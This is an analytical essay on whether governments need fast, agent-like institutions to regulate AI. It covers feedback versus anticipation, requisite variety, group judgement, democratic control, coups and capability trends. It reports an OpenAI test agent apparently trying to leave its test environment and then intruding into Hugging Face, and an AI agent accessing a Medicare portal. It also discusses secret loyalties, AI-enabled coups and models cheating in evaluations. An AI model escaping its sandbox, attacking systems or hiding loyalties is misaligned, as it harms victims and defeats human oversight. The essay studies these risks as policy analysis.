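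Instead of relying on feedback, a regulator can respond to the cause of an error before the error happens. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a cow in an icy wind. The cow can generate heat after its blood cools, but nerves in its skin usually detect the cold first, and its body warms up before its blood temperature falls. They call feedback "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" by comparison. Testing an AI model before release is like the cow's nerves detecting the cold, while investigating incidents after release is feedback. A regulator that relies on incidents needs speed much more than one that tests models before release.

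### Where the time goes

Response lag is the time from an event to an effective official response. It is the sum of the time taken to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. Suppose a hypothetical agency takes 30 days to detect a dangerous use of an AI model, 120 days to decide and 60 days to act, for a total of 210 days. If an AI monitoring system cuts detection to one day, the total falls by about 14%, to 181 days.

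In an agency like this one, a large gain must come mostly from faster decisions. Even if the agency could detect and act instantly, it would still take 120 days to decide. If it cut detection to one day and took as long to act as it does now, it would have to decide in 44 days to halve the total to 105. If it decided in one day and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 91 days, a reduction of 57%.

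An AI agent could make those decisions, but there are other ways to save the time. A legislature could make part of the decision in advance by giving an agency standing power to suspend a model. The agency could also hear objections after a temporary suspension instead of before it, or prepare to act while it is still deciding. Each of these changes has a drawback, because some of the 120 days may exist to let people object or to prevent mistakes.

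A 14% cut in response time can prevent much more than 14% of the harm. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the cut prevents about 14% of it. But if total harm doubles every 29 days, responding 29 days sooner halves it, and if harm doubles every 10 days, responding 29 days sooner reduces it to less than a seventh. At that faster rate, though, harm would still double about 18 times in the remaining 181 days, so the agency would still be far too slow. Faster detection helps most when harm grows quickly enough for a month to matter but slowly enough for the remaining six months to be bearable.

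### Whether a regulator must model what it regulates

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than the paper's title suggests. The title appears to set a further requirement, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, which might mean that only something like an advanced AI could regulate one.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy, or how widely the outcomes are spread. Under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to a single outcome. If the regulator sometimes responded to the same state with actions that led to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring one of those actions. If several actions would produce the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed action for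 each state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model of the system.

This is a weak sense of "model". An office that blocks every AI system that fails a test and allows every system that passes has a fixed action for each result, which could make it a "model" without any deeper understanding of AI. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. Because they define success as predictability, a regulator that always produced the same disaster would count as optimal.

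Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so a regulator that merely copied the system's state would qualify. He then proves that a regulator must hold a genuine internal model under four conditions:

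- It has to make the best possible decisions.
- Its information arrives in stages, so it must remember some of it.
- Remembering is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- Later information can present it with so many different problems that any difference in what it believes about the system might matter.

An agency that must prepare for almost anything an AI model might do next year nearly meets the last condition. But real agencies do not make optimal decisions, and an agency that only grants or refuses licences faces only one kind of problem.

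Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader result, that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, the model the observer attributes to the system may be trivial, and it depends partly on how the observer chooses to see the system. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C satisfies the theorem, but it is not an agent under the definition Miehling and colleagues use, because it cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

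### What recent work on AI agents adds

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (January 2026) relies on cybernetics more directly. It presents Ashby's law as a requirement that a regulator have "at least as much complexity and speed" as the system it regulates. This misstates the law, which concerns the number of distinct responses a regulator has and includes speed only as an assumption. The essay also cites Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, on how lag degrades control. This is a much sounder reason to worry about slow institutions, but degraded control may still be good enough.

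Its author, Wolfgang Rohde, recommends a "Governance Twin", a system that would run beside an AI system, monitor it for changes in behaviour and let people intervene. He and two colleagues had already proposed it in 2025. The Twin would reduce response lag mainly by speeding up detection, since people would still decide whether to step in. Rohde reports no trial of it. His main practical example is an anonymised cyber operation from 2025, in which people chose the targets and approved escalation while AI agents made the decisions in between. The example suggests that existing safeguards can fail, which is some evidence that AI outpaces institutions. It does not show that a Governance Twin would have stopped the operation, or that stricter limits on access would have failed to stop it.

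Rohde asserts that this kind of oversight is necessary but does not prove it. His conclusion also takes the widespread use of AI agents for granted: "That choice has already been made." A government that accepts this gives up the option of restricting where people may use the agents, which makes fast oversight look much more necessary.

Miehling and colleagues make a weaker claim. They use feedback loops to explain how groups of AI agents behave, and say that a systems theory would not immediately solve the risks these agents pose. Their work is a good reason to test agents together as well as separately, but it does not prove that a regulator must resemble the agents it regulates.

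### Making the problem smaller

Ashby contrasts two kinds of defence. A fencer watches his opponent and answers each attack with a different parry, whereas a tortoise's shell blocks many kinds of blow without the tortoise having to identify them. People who argue for agent-like institutions tend to assume that regulators must work as the fencer does, identifying each threat and choosing a response to it.

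The shell breaks the assumption that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. When outcomes repeat within a column, Ashby's minimum falls. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects the popular claim that a regulator must always have as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving around more or moving around less.

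The earlier example can show how much difference this makes:

| Situation | Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original example | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| The regulator gains 56 more responses | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Limits on access leave only 8 disturbances | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Each response has the same effect on 4 disturbances at a time | 64 | 8 | 2 |
| One response has the same effect on all 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

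Switching off an AI model comes close to the last row. It stops misuse of that copy whether users were writing malware or planning fraud, but it also stops everyone else from using it. Limits on access are less drastic. For example, a hospital could let an AI agent read appointment records but give it no way to send money or change prescriptions, which would leave its supervisors far fewer possible failures to prepare for.

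A regulator can also slow an activity. A cap on the number of payments an AI agent may make each hour gives officials more time to notice a fault before the losses become large. Requiring permission before release, as Amodei proposes, goes further. The regulator then moves first by law, as Ashby assumes, even if testing takes months. But it must still be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

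Where fast action is unavoidable, it need not come from the top. Beer developed a theory of viable systems, meaning systems capable of independent existence. Its central principle is recursion, which means that every viable system contains other viable systems and belongs to a larger one. For instance, a factory might belong to a company, and the company to an industry. Rowell (2004) explains that each viable system needs five functions, beginning with autonomous action by its parts and the coordination of those actions. Local units deal with most disturbances themselves, while higher levels set direction and step in when the local units cannot cope.

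Beer's largest application of the model was in Chile from 1971 to 1973, under President Salvador Allende. Telex machines sent data from across the country to a central computer, which returned alerts to every level from the factory to the ministry, according to *They Laughed at Noah*. A cloud company could cut off a misbehaving AI agent within seconds, under limits that a regulator reviews twice a year. Financial exchanges divide the work similarly when they halt trading automatically.

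Beer's design supports delegation and fast local responses but gives little support to unity, if unity means that one body decides everything. Ashby argued that a dictator's capacity to regulate a country is only that of one person, though he said this claim still needed testing. A central AI regulator would have more capacity than one person, but it would still have to leave most disturbances to others.

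Defenders of agent-like institutions can reply that some harms spread before any such limit takes effect. If the number of computers infected by a malicious program doubles every hour, one infected computer becomes more than 16 million in a day, so an official who takes a day to order a halt acts much too late. A government also cannot recall a model after its developer has made its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, available for anyone to download. Passing a law to limit access may take years, while people keep using AI agents without the limit.

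This reply is right that some defences must act automatically. But the agency that oversees a pre-set stop can still deliberate slowly, as long as it approves the stop before the program appears. Even a very fast regulator would also respond too late to some harms. A response within three hours would catch the program when it had infected about eight computers. If the number of infected computers doubled every minute instead, it would pass 16 million in 24 minutes, and the same response would be too late to contain the program. Against such a program, a government would depend almost entirely on the limits and automatic defences already in place.

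## What speed and unity cost in democratic control

A government could build institutions fast enough to govern advanced AI, but they might not be worth building if citizens lost control of them. The fourth step of the argument, that the drawbacks of agent-like capabilities are bearable, depends on how likely this loss of control is. Unity, speed and delegation each threaten democratic control in a different way, so a safeguard against one threat may not protect against the others.

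### How a divided body reaches one view

Suppose three commissioners, Adams, Brook and Chen, must decide whether to suspend an AI model. The law tells them to suspend it if it is dangerous and its safeguards fail, and otherwise to leave it on the market. They vote as follows:

| | The model is dangerous | Its safeguards fail | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brook | Yes | No | No |
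| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each commissioner's own answers are consistent. The commission has found that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards fail. The law therefore requires a suspension, but the commission has voted against one.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's work on courts with several judges, and shows that it can also arise when a government votes on its budget.

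To hold a consistent position, the commission must overrule a majority on at least one question. If it suspends the model, it overrules Brook and Chen, who both voted against suspension. If it leaves the model on the market, it must deny either that the model is dangerous or that the safeguards fail, and two commissioners affirmed each claim. If it announces only the vote on suspension and takes no position on the facts, it will have no reason to give a court that most commissioners accept. Brook voted no because she thinks the safeguards work, and Chen voted no because he thinks the model is harmless, and the other two commissioners reject each of those reasons.

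The same thing can happen over several months. In March the commission rules that models with a certain ability are dangerous, and in June it rules that a certain kind of filter fails. In September it considers a model with that ability and that filter, and most commissioners vote to take no action. The majority decided every vote, yet no developer could have predicted the result from the earlier rulings. A group agent, whose judgements are coherent over time, would have to make its September decision consistent with its March and June rulings.

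No cleverer voting system removes the problem entirely. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), proved that no rule for combining people's judgements can meet four conditions at once:

- It works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- The group's judgements are consistent, and it reaches one on every question.
- The group's judgement on each question depends only on what members think about that question, and in the same way for every question.
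- Every member counts equally.

The proof applies whenever the questions include two separate claims and a third that combines them, as the commission's do. According to List, later work showed that if a group stops weighting its members equally but keeps the other three conditions, it must adopt one member's views on everything.

A unified regulator can avoid dictatorship by relaxing a different condition. It could require unanimity, but then it would often reach no judgement, though it would never contradict itself. It could also appoint people who think alike. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Adams, Brook and Chen can't be lined up this way because each disagrees with the other two on one question, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only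 two ends.

Appointing like-minded people is probably the worst option for democratic control, since it achieves unity by leaving out dissenters. A better option is to vote on the facts and let the law settle the rest. The commission would then suspend the model against the wishes of two of its three members, but a majority would have accepted each of the reasons for doing so. But this gives power to whoever divides the decision into questions. It also tempts members to vote insincerely. Brook, for example, could block the suspension by voting that the model is harmless.

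If each commissioner were equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views, a three-member commission would contradict itself about 9% of the time. The figure approaches 25% for a very large commission. Real commissioners share evidence and don't vote at random, so these figures show only that the problem need not be rare.

Software meant to give an agency one consistent policy must resolve such conflicts by some rule, and if the commissioners don't choose the rule, the software's designers do. According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), a state can be a group agent even while its members have deep and lasting conflicts about its direction. Coherence requires only that a majority sometimes lose on a particular question, and dissent can otherwise continue. Such losses seem acceptable if the rule for resolving conflicts is public and an elected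 legislature can change it.

### Speed against deliberation

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a decisive executive in *Federalist 70*, an essay of March 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He wanted a single president instead of a council, because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch". He argued that a feeble executive means bad government in practice, whatever the theory behind it, and that an energetic one protects the community from foreign attack and liberty from ambition, faction and anarchy. People who want agent-like regulators make a similar argument about AI.

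But Hamilton wanted this speed only in the executive. He favored pairing a single executive with a large legislature, which he thought better suited to deliberation and to winning the people's confidence. He wrote that quick decisions in a legislature are more often harmful than helpful, because disagreement there restrains the majority. He also insisted that the executive depend on the people and be responsible to them. A single president helps with that, since voters know whom to blame. An AI agent has the speed Hamilton admired, but voters can't remove it from office, so a person has to answer for what it does.

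One argument for slow deliberation is that it reveals mistakes. Suppose each of 20 outside experts has a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a draft rule. The chance that at least one of them notices is 88% if all 20 have time to read the draft, but only 27% if three do. This assumes that the experts miss flaws independently of one another and that the agency listens to them. Another argument is that slowness protects dissent. People who would suffer from a rule need time to hear about it, work out what it would do to them, find allies and perhaps hire a lawyer.

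AI weakens the argument that delay gives agencies time to find mistakes more than the argument that it gives dissent time to form. An AI system can read a draft rule in minutes, so an agency might find many of the flaws without waiting months. It is much harder to help several thousand small businesses discover sooner that they share a grievance.

The political theorist William Scheuerman explains in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) why Hamilton's division of labour may not last. Under liberal constitutions, legislatures are meant to deliberate about general rules for the future, courts to review past events, and executives to deal with the present. As social and economic life speeds up, statutes go out of date sooner. Legislatures then give more discretion to executives, which seem better suited to the pace. Scheuerman regards this as a threat to democracy.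 His argument depends on the assumption that legislatures can't speed up much without losing what makes them deliberative, and it doesn't show that executives use their extra discretion well.

A mistake made quickly also does less harm if the government can reverse it. The American government could withdraw its June directive against Anthropic's models, but a government can't take back a cyberattack it launched by mistake.

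Pre-set stops are compatible with Hamilton and Scheuerman's concerns, since a legislature can debate the stops in advance. *The Agentic State* proposes letting AI agents adjust rules and thresholds with little human intervention. This is much harder to reconcile with those concerns, because it would move part of the legislature's work to machines that act as fast as an executive or faster.

### The corridor between too much state and too little

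Slow government has disadvantages for democracy too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect free societies. It defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the top 10% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Bullock and colleagues build on the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that Hammond also uses in *AI and Leviathan*. Liberty survives in the corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state so powerful that it suppresses society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. There, the state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. The corridor is narrow because both keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can suddenly favour one of them. For example, Bullock and colleagues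 cite an argument that factory employment helped to bring about democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

AI could shift power towards governments or towards the people they govern. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AI could let them analyse camera feeds, payments and messages continuously. But people could also use AI to create false identities or financial structures too intricate for officials to follow, and billions of AI agents might produce more activity than any government could monitor. Digital payments similarly made ordinary purchases easier for states to trace, while Bitcoin created new ways to launder money.

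Many laws are tolerable partly because nobody enforces them perfectly, so cheap monitoring can make a state more oppressive even if it passes no new laws. For example, many drivers roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police officers usually have the discretion to let them. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, which led to a federal safety recall in 2022. Bullock and colleagues say it would be draconian to hold people to the same standard.

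They look for such effects at three levels. The lowest is the individual decision. A capable AI official could weigh special circumstances that simpler software ignores, and could examine rich people's complicated tax returns as readily as poor people's simple ones. But nobody can punish an AI system as they would a person, and if many agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

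At the level of the organisation, software has already helped to turn some agencies into "system-level" bureaucracies, in which few officials exercise discretion over individual cases. An AGI might run a whole agency by making copies of itself. This could help a legislature, since its instructions would pass through fewer people with aims of their own. But Bullock and colleagues think that centralised control may be the most important danger. If people can control AGI, and nobody deliberately spreads that control, very few people will end up making the decisions. Reliable obedience, which AI developers often treat as a safety goal, would make this problem worse. Outside government, new organisations built around thousands of AI agents might outcompete traditional institutions, which would push society towards the absent Leviathan.

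A citizen might have a "digital twin", an AI model of her preferences that gives her views to the government or even votes for her. Bullock and colleagues suggest that she could reasonably use a twin as her proxy if it represented her interests accurately 99% of the time. The government would hear from far more people on far more questions. But in a country with 50 million voters, a 1% error rate would mean 500,000 wrong votes on each question, which could decide a close result if the errors leaned one way. Bullock and colleagues also worry about manipulation, and ask whether people who delegate their political participation lose some of their dignity. Outsiders could also use AI to undermine elections, which would weaken the state's legitimacy.

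Their account is useful mainly as a list of ways things could go wrong, and it doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It also predicts danger in both directions, so almost any bad outcome would seem to confirm it. An official could not use it to tell whether a reform would move her country towards the middle of the corridor or out of it. For instance, a tool that detects illegal chip exports strengthens the state against companies, but officials could adapt it to monitor political donations.

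Automation doesn't always centralise control. Bullock and colleagues point to Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to other people's posts. The system favours a note if people from different political sides find it helpful, and anyone can inspect the code. In a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock recommends that a human official formally approve high-stakes decisions. That would keep someone responsible, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that agent-like institutions are meant to provide.

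### Officials who can refuse

Coups, which Bullock and colleagues mention only briefly, are the main subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to process them, and any of these people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader could do without the people who might refuse.

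Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. There is about a 92% chance that at least one will. If 50 copies of one AI model hold those posts, they may all respond in the same way. A model with a 5% chance of refusing would then stop the order only 5% of the time. A government that replaced the officials one at a time might not notice the loss, because each official alone was a weak check.

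Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to serve him while it appears to serve its users. This matters for governments that buy their agents from private companies. Another danger is that a few people, perhaps at the top of a company or government, get exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

The argument holds only if AI becomes capable enough to replace most of the soldiers and officials a coup would need, a small group can control the AI's loyalties, and nobody else has comparable AI to resist with. An agency that uses AI to sort complaints meets none of these conditions. The argument applies much more strongly to plans to automate the police, the armed forces, or the offices that issue emergency orders.

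### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose control of their institutions without a coup or anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its policies, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does most of this work, that reason weakens. Citizens might keep the vote but lose much of the bargaining power that made governments respect it. Losing economic influence could also cost people political influence, because companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for policies that made the state depend on citizens even less.

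This assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all important work, and that competition pushes institutions to use it even if their leaders have doubts. It also assumes that institutions respond to people largely because they need them. The argument about factory workers supports that last assumption, but Norway complicates it. The country became rich from oil, which needs few workers for the revenue it produces, and remained a strong democracy. Its democratic institutions were already well established, which suggests that such institutions can survive when the state depends somewhat less on its people. However, Norway still relied on its citizens to staff its government and most of its economy, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a state hardly needed them.

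In *AGI and Democracy* (early 2024), Lazar and Pascal describe a related way to lose democratic control, through deference rather than lost bargaining power. If AGI governs better than people do, people will be tempted to let it carry out tasks, then choose the tasks, and finally set society's priorities. As threats arrive faster than people can process them, the public may give AGI "blanket authority" to act. The argument for agent-like institutions starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion.

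Lazar and Pascal don't expect human supervision to prevent this. They call it "a doomed project" to automate a task and then rely on people to oversee it at critical moments. That is too sweeping, since airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades with very few crashes. But pilots train regularly to take over, and few government offices do anything similar.

The difficulty for the fourth step is that each reform may look tolerable on its own. An agency might automate routine licensing one year, inspections the next and appeals a few years later, with a good case each time. The loss of control would come from the reforms' combined effect, which nobody had voted on.

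### Which replies answer which objections

Defenders of agent-like institutions can reply that inaction also transfers power. Lazar and Pascal themselves say the choice to pursue AGI now belongs to "a few people at very few companies". In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) similarly argue that the law often recognizes the power of AI systems only after design choices have reshaped society. These points refute the idea that a slow government leaves democratic control unchanged, and they are a good answer to people who fear only the despotic Leviathan.

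But they support stronger public authority in general, and a government can gain some of that authority by ordinary means. A law that forbids companies to release untested models takes power from them without putting an AI agent in any public office. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI at all, and suggest a publicly funded alternative to the companies' research. A government that rents its AI agents from the companies it regulates might give those companies more power than it takes from them.

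Another reply is that governments can require their AI agents to obey the law and log what they do. This is most useful against coups, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend something like it. If one well-tested model reliably refuses illegal orders, it will refuse them in all 50 posts, which is better protection than 50 officials who each have a 5% chance of refusing. That protection depends on who can retrain the model and who tells it what the law means in an emergency. If the president can do both, the requirement gives little protection against the president.

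Logs mostly serve accountability, but they also help with the discursive dilemma, because a commission can record which majority it overruled and under what rule. Someone still has to answer for what the logs show. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral agency, or if someone else has taken on liability for it. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous and that an AI system's quality can be checked in other ways. He adds that liability can plausibly be transferred only where existing principles of group responsibility justify it. This suggests that a government agency should answer for the AI agents it deploys as it would for its staff.

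A government can also divide its AI systems among rival branches, as Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas propose. This is the best answer to the centralisation of control, and it makes coups harder, because a president who controlled the executive's agents would still face those of the courts and the legislature. However, it gives up much of the unity that some reformers want, and it has to be done early. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose checks and balances among people, states, companies and the most powerful AI systems, but only for liberal democracies with market economies, because such checks require a government that can distribute power.

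None of these replies does much to address gradual disempowerment. All three branches of government could run on lawful, well-logged AI agents that check one another perfectly and still have little need for the public. The argument that inaction is dangerous doesn't help much either, because faster adoption could make people unnecessary sooner.

A better answer would be to keep some state roles that only people can perform. Expiry dates on official powers would help, as would trained staff who can step in for the AI systems. Both would make a government slower and more expensive than a rival that automated everything. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that kind of competition to erode such protections, so they may last only if several governments agree to keep them.

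## How long AI incidents and official responses took

A society has less reason to accept these risks to democratic control if its government can already respond to AI in time. According to the first two steps of the argument, it cannot, because AI outpaces institutions and ordinary means cannot close the gap. Both claims can be tested against measurements of AI progress and dated records of incidents.

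### How fast AI's abilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long skilled people would take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

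The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, makes similar estimates for cyberattack tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of eight months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data at the 80% standard. At that pace, the tasks that AI can complete become about seven times as long each year.

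These estimates are rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. AISI has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks cannot establish the upper limit of its ability. For much the same reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

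Even an exact doubling time would be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. A model therefore improves much less when its horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 than when it grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

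*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where software can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No software can check whether a new model is safe enough to release, so time horizons are a poor guide to how well AI could help a regulator with that decision.

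Any gap would widen faster if AI had begun to speed up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this question, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use.

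METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Later that month OpenAI published richer data about its own research and, on a similar measure, found only a small speed-up. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies differ or only measured differently. A government trying to learn how fast AI is advancing would have the same problem, and better software would not solve it.

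### Why growth in capability is not growth in harm

A time horizon describes performance in tests, and a model that succeeds half the time may be of little use at work. One of the researchers behind the measure warned in a January note for METR (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

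Data from real work are rarer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Using figures like these, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. He is probably right about what AI can do, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is not slow progress, even if it is slower than the forecasts he criticises.

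Harm can grow more slowly than capability or much faster, because it also depends on how many people use a model, what they or their agents attempt, and how well others defend themselves. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month to break into companies' systems and 2% succeed, causing 20 breaches. If better models double the success rate, there will be 40. If defenders then use the same models to close half of the openings, the number falls back to 20. But if cheap agents also let attackers make ten times as many attempts, there will be 200 breaches despite the better defences.

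In AISI's most realistic tests, Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. But the networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access. AISI says its evidence does not show how such abilities would carry over to defended systems. Records of real incidents are a better test of whether institutions respond too slowly, though there are still few of them.

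### What the dates show

In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai pieced together the dates from people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said their report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

An OpenAI agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July 2026. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible only after that disclosure. The two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next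 day. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training.

In a second case, an AI agent reportedly gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

Legislation took years. "Buy now, pay later" lenders let shoppers delay a payment without interest, and an exemption kept most of these loans outside British credit regulation. Rathi's figure of about six years covers the time until the FCA gained authority over them. Christopher Woolard's review for the FCA recommended regulation in February 2021. The government made the necessary law in July 2025, and it took effect a year later.

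The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

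The table divides the time each response took into detecting, deciding and acting, as far as the dates allow. It also includes the US directive of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models.

| Response | Detecting | Deciding | Acting | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stops the intrusion | Under a day, apparently | About 2 days, including action | Included | Little delay |
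| OpenAI identifies its agents and announces a training pause | About 9 days | Up to 29 days, including action | Included | Slow detection, then a company decision |
| US government responds to the Medicare access | 84 days until it knew | Unknown | Unknown | Slow detection or non-disclosure |
| UK regulates "buy now, pay later" | Months | About 4 years 5 months | 1 year | Missing legal power and political choice |
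| EU applies its main high-risk duties | Does not apply | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 4 months | Political choice and unfinished standards |
| US suspends Anthropic's newest models | At most 3 days from publication of their safety documents, including the decision | Included | Hours | Little delay |

### Which delays AI agents could shorten

OpenAI is the clearest example of slow detection. It took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had apparently noticed the intruder quickly. Several people told Reuters that OpenAI had seen strange behaviour from its models before the attack. Software that monitored the agents continuously might have cut the nine days to hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a freely downloadable Chinese AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell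 Hugging Face*.

This case is good evidence that AI can speed up detection and containment. But companies, not governments, had the data and could act on it within hours. The case is at least as strong an argument for requiring developers to monitor their own agents as it is for putting AI agents inside a regulator.

Testing a model before release is also a kind of detection, and human work accounts for much of the time it takes. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day in theory. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and several people check any run in which the model may have cheated. AI agents could restart failed runs overnight, but if they also replaced the people who check for cheating, the testers would have to trust one AI system's judgement of another.

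Non-disclosure needs a different remedy. Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had published the exact date of the attack by 24 July. Hugging Face's co-founder did give the date to Reuters that day. In the Medicare case, the two dates do not show when the agent's developer noticed. If the developer knew within a day, a duty to report within 72 hours would have cut the government's wait from 84 days to about four, without using AI. If nobody noticed until September, an AI system that monitored the portal for the government might have helped more.

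California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). In November, a business group called for mandatory reporting and for federal power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, members of both parties in the House of Representatives launched a group that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. The group will rely on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services, so it may learn only what those contacts choose to share.

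The delay in regulating "buy now, pay later" lending was mostly due to the FCA's lack of legal power. The FCA had known about the problem for more than five years before the new regime began, and faster monitoring would not have given it authority over the lenders. A regulator can act early only on the parts of a problem that its existing powers cover. The FCA did so in February 2022, for example, when it used general consumer law to get four large lenders to change their contract terms.

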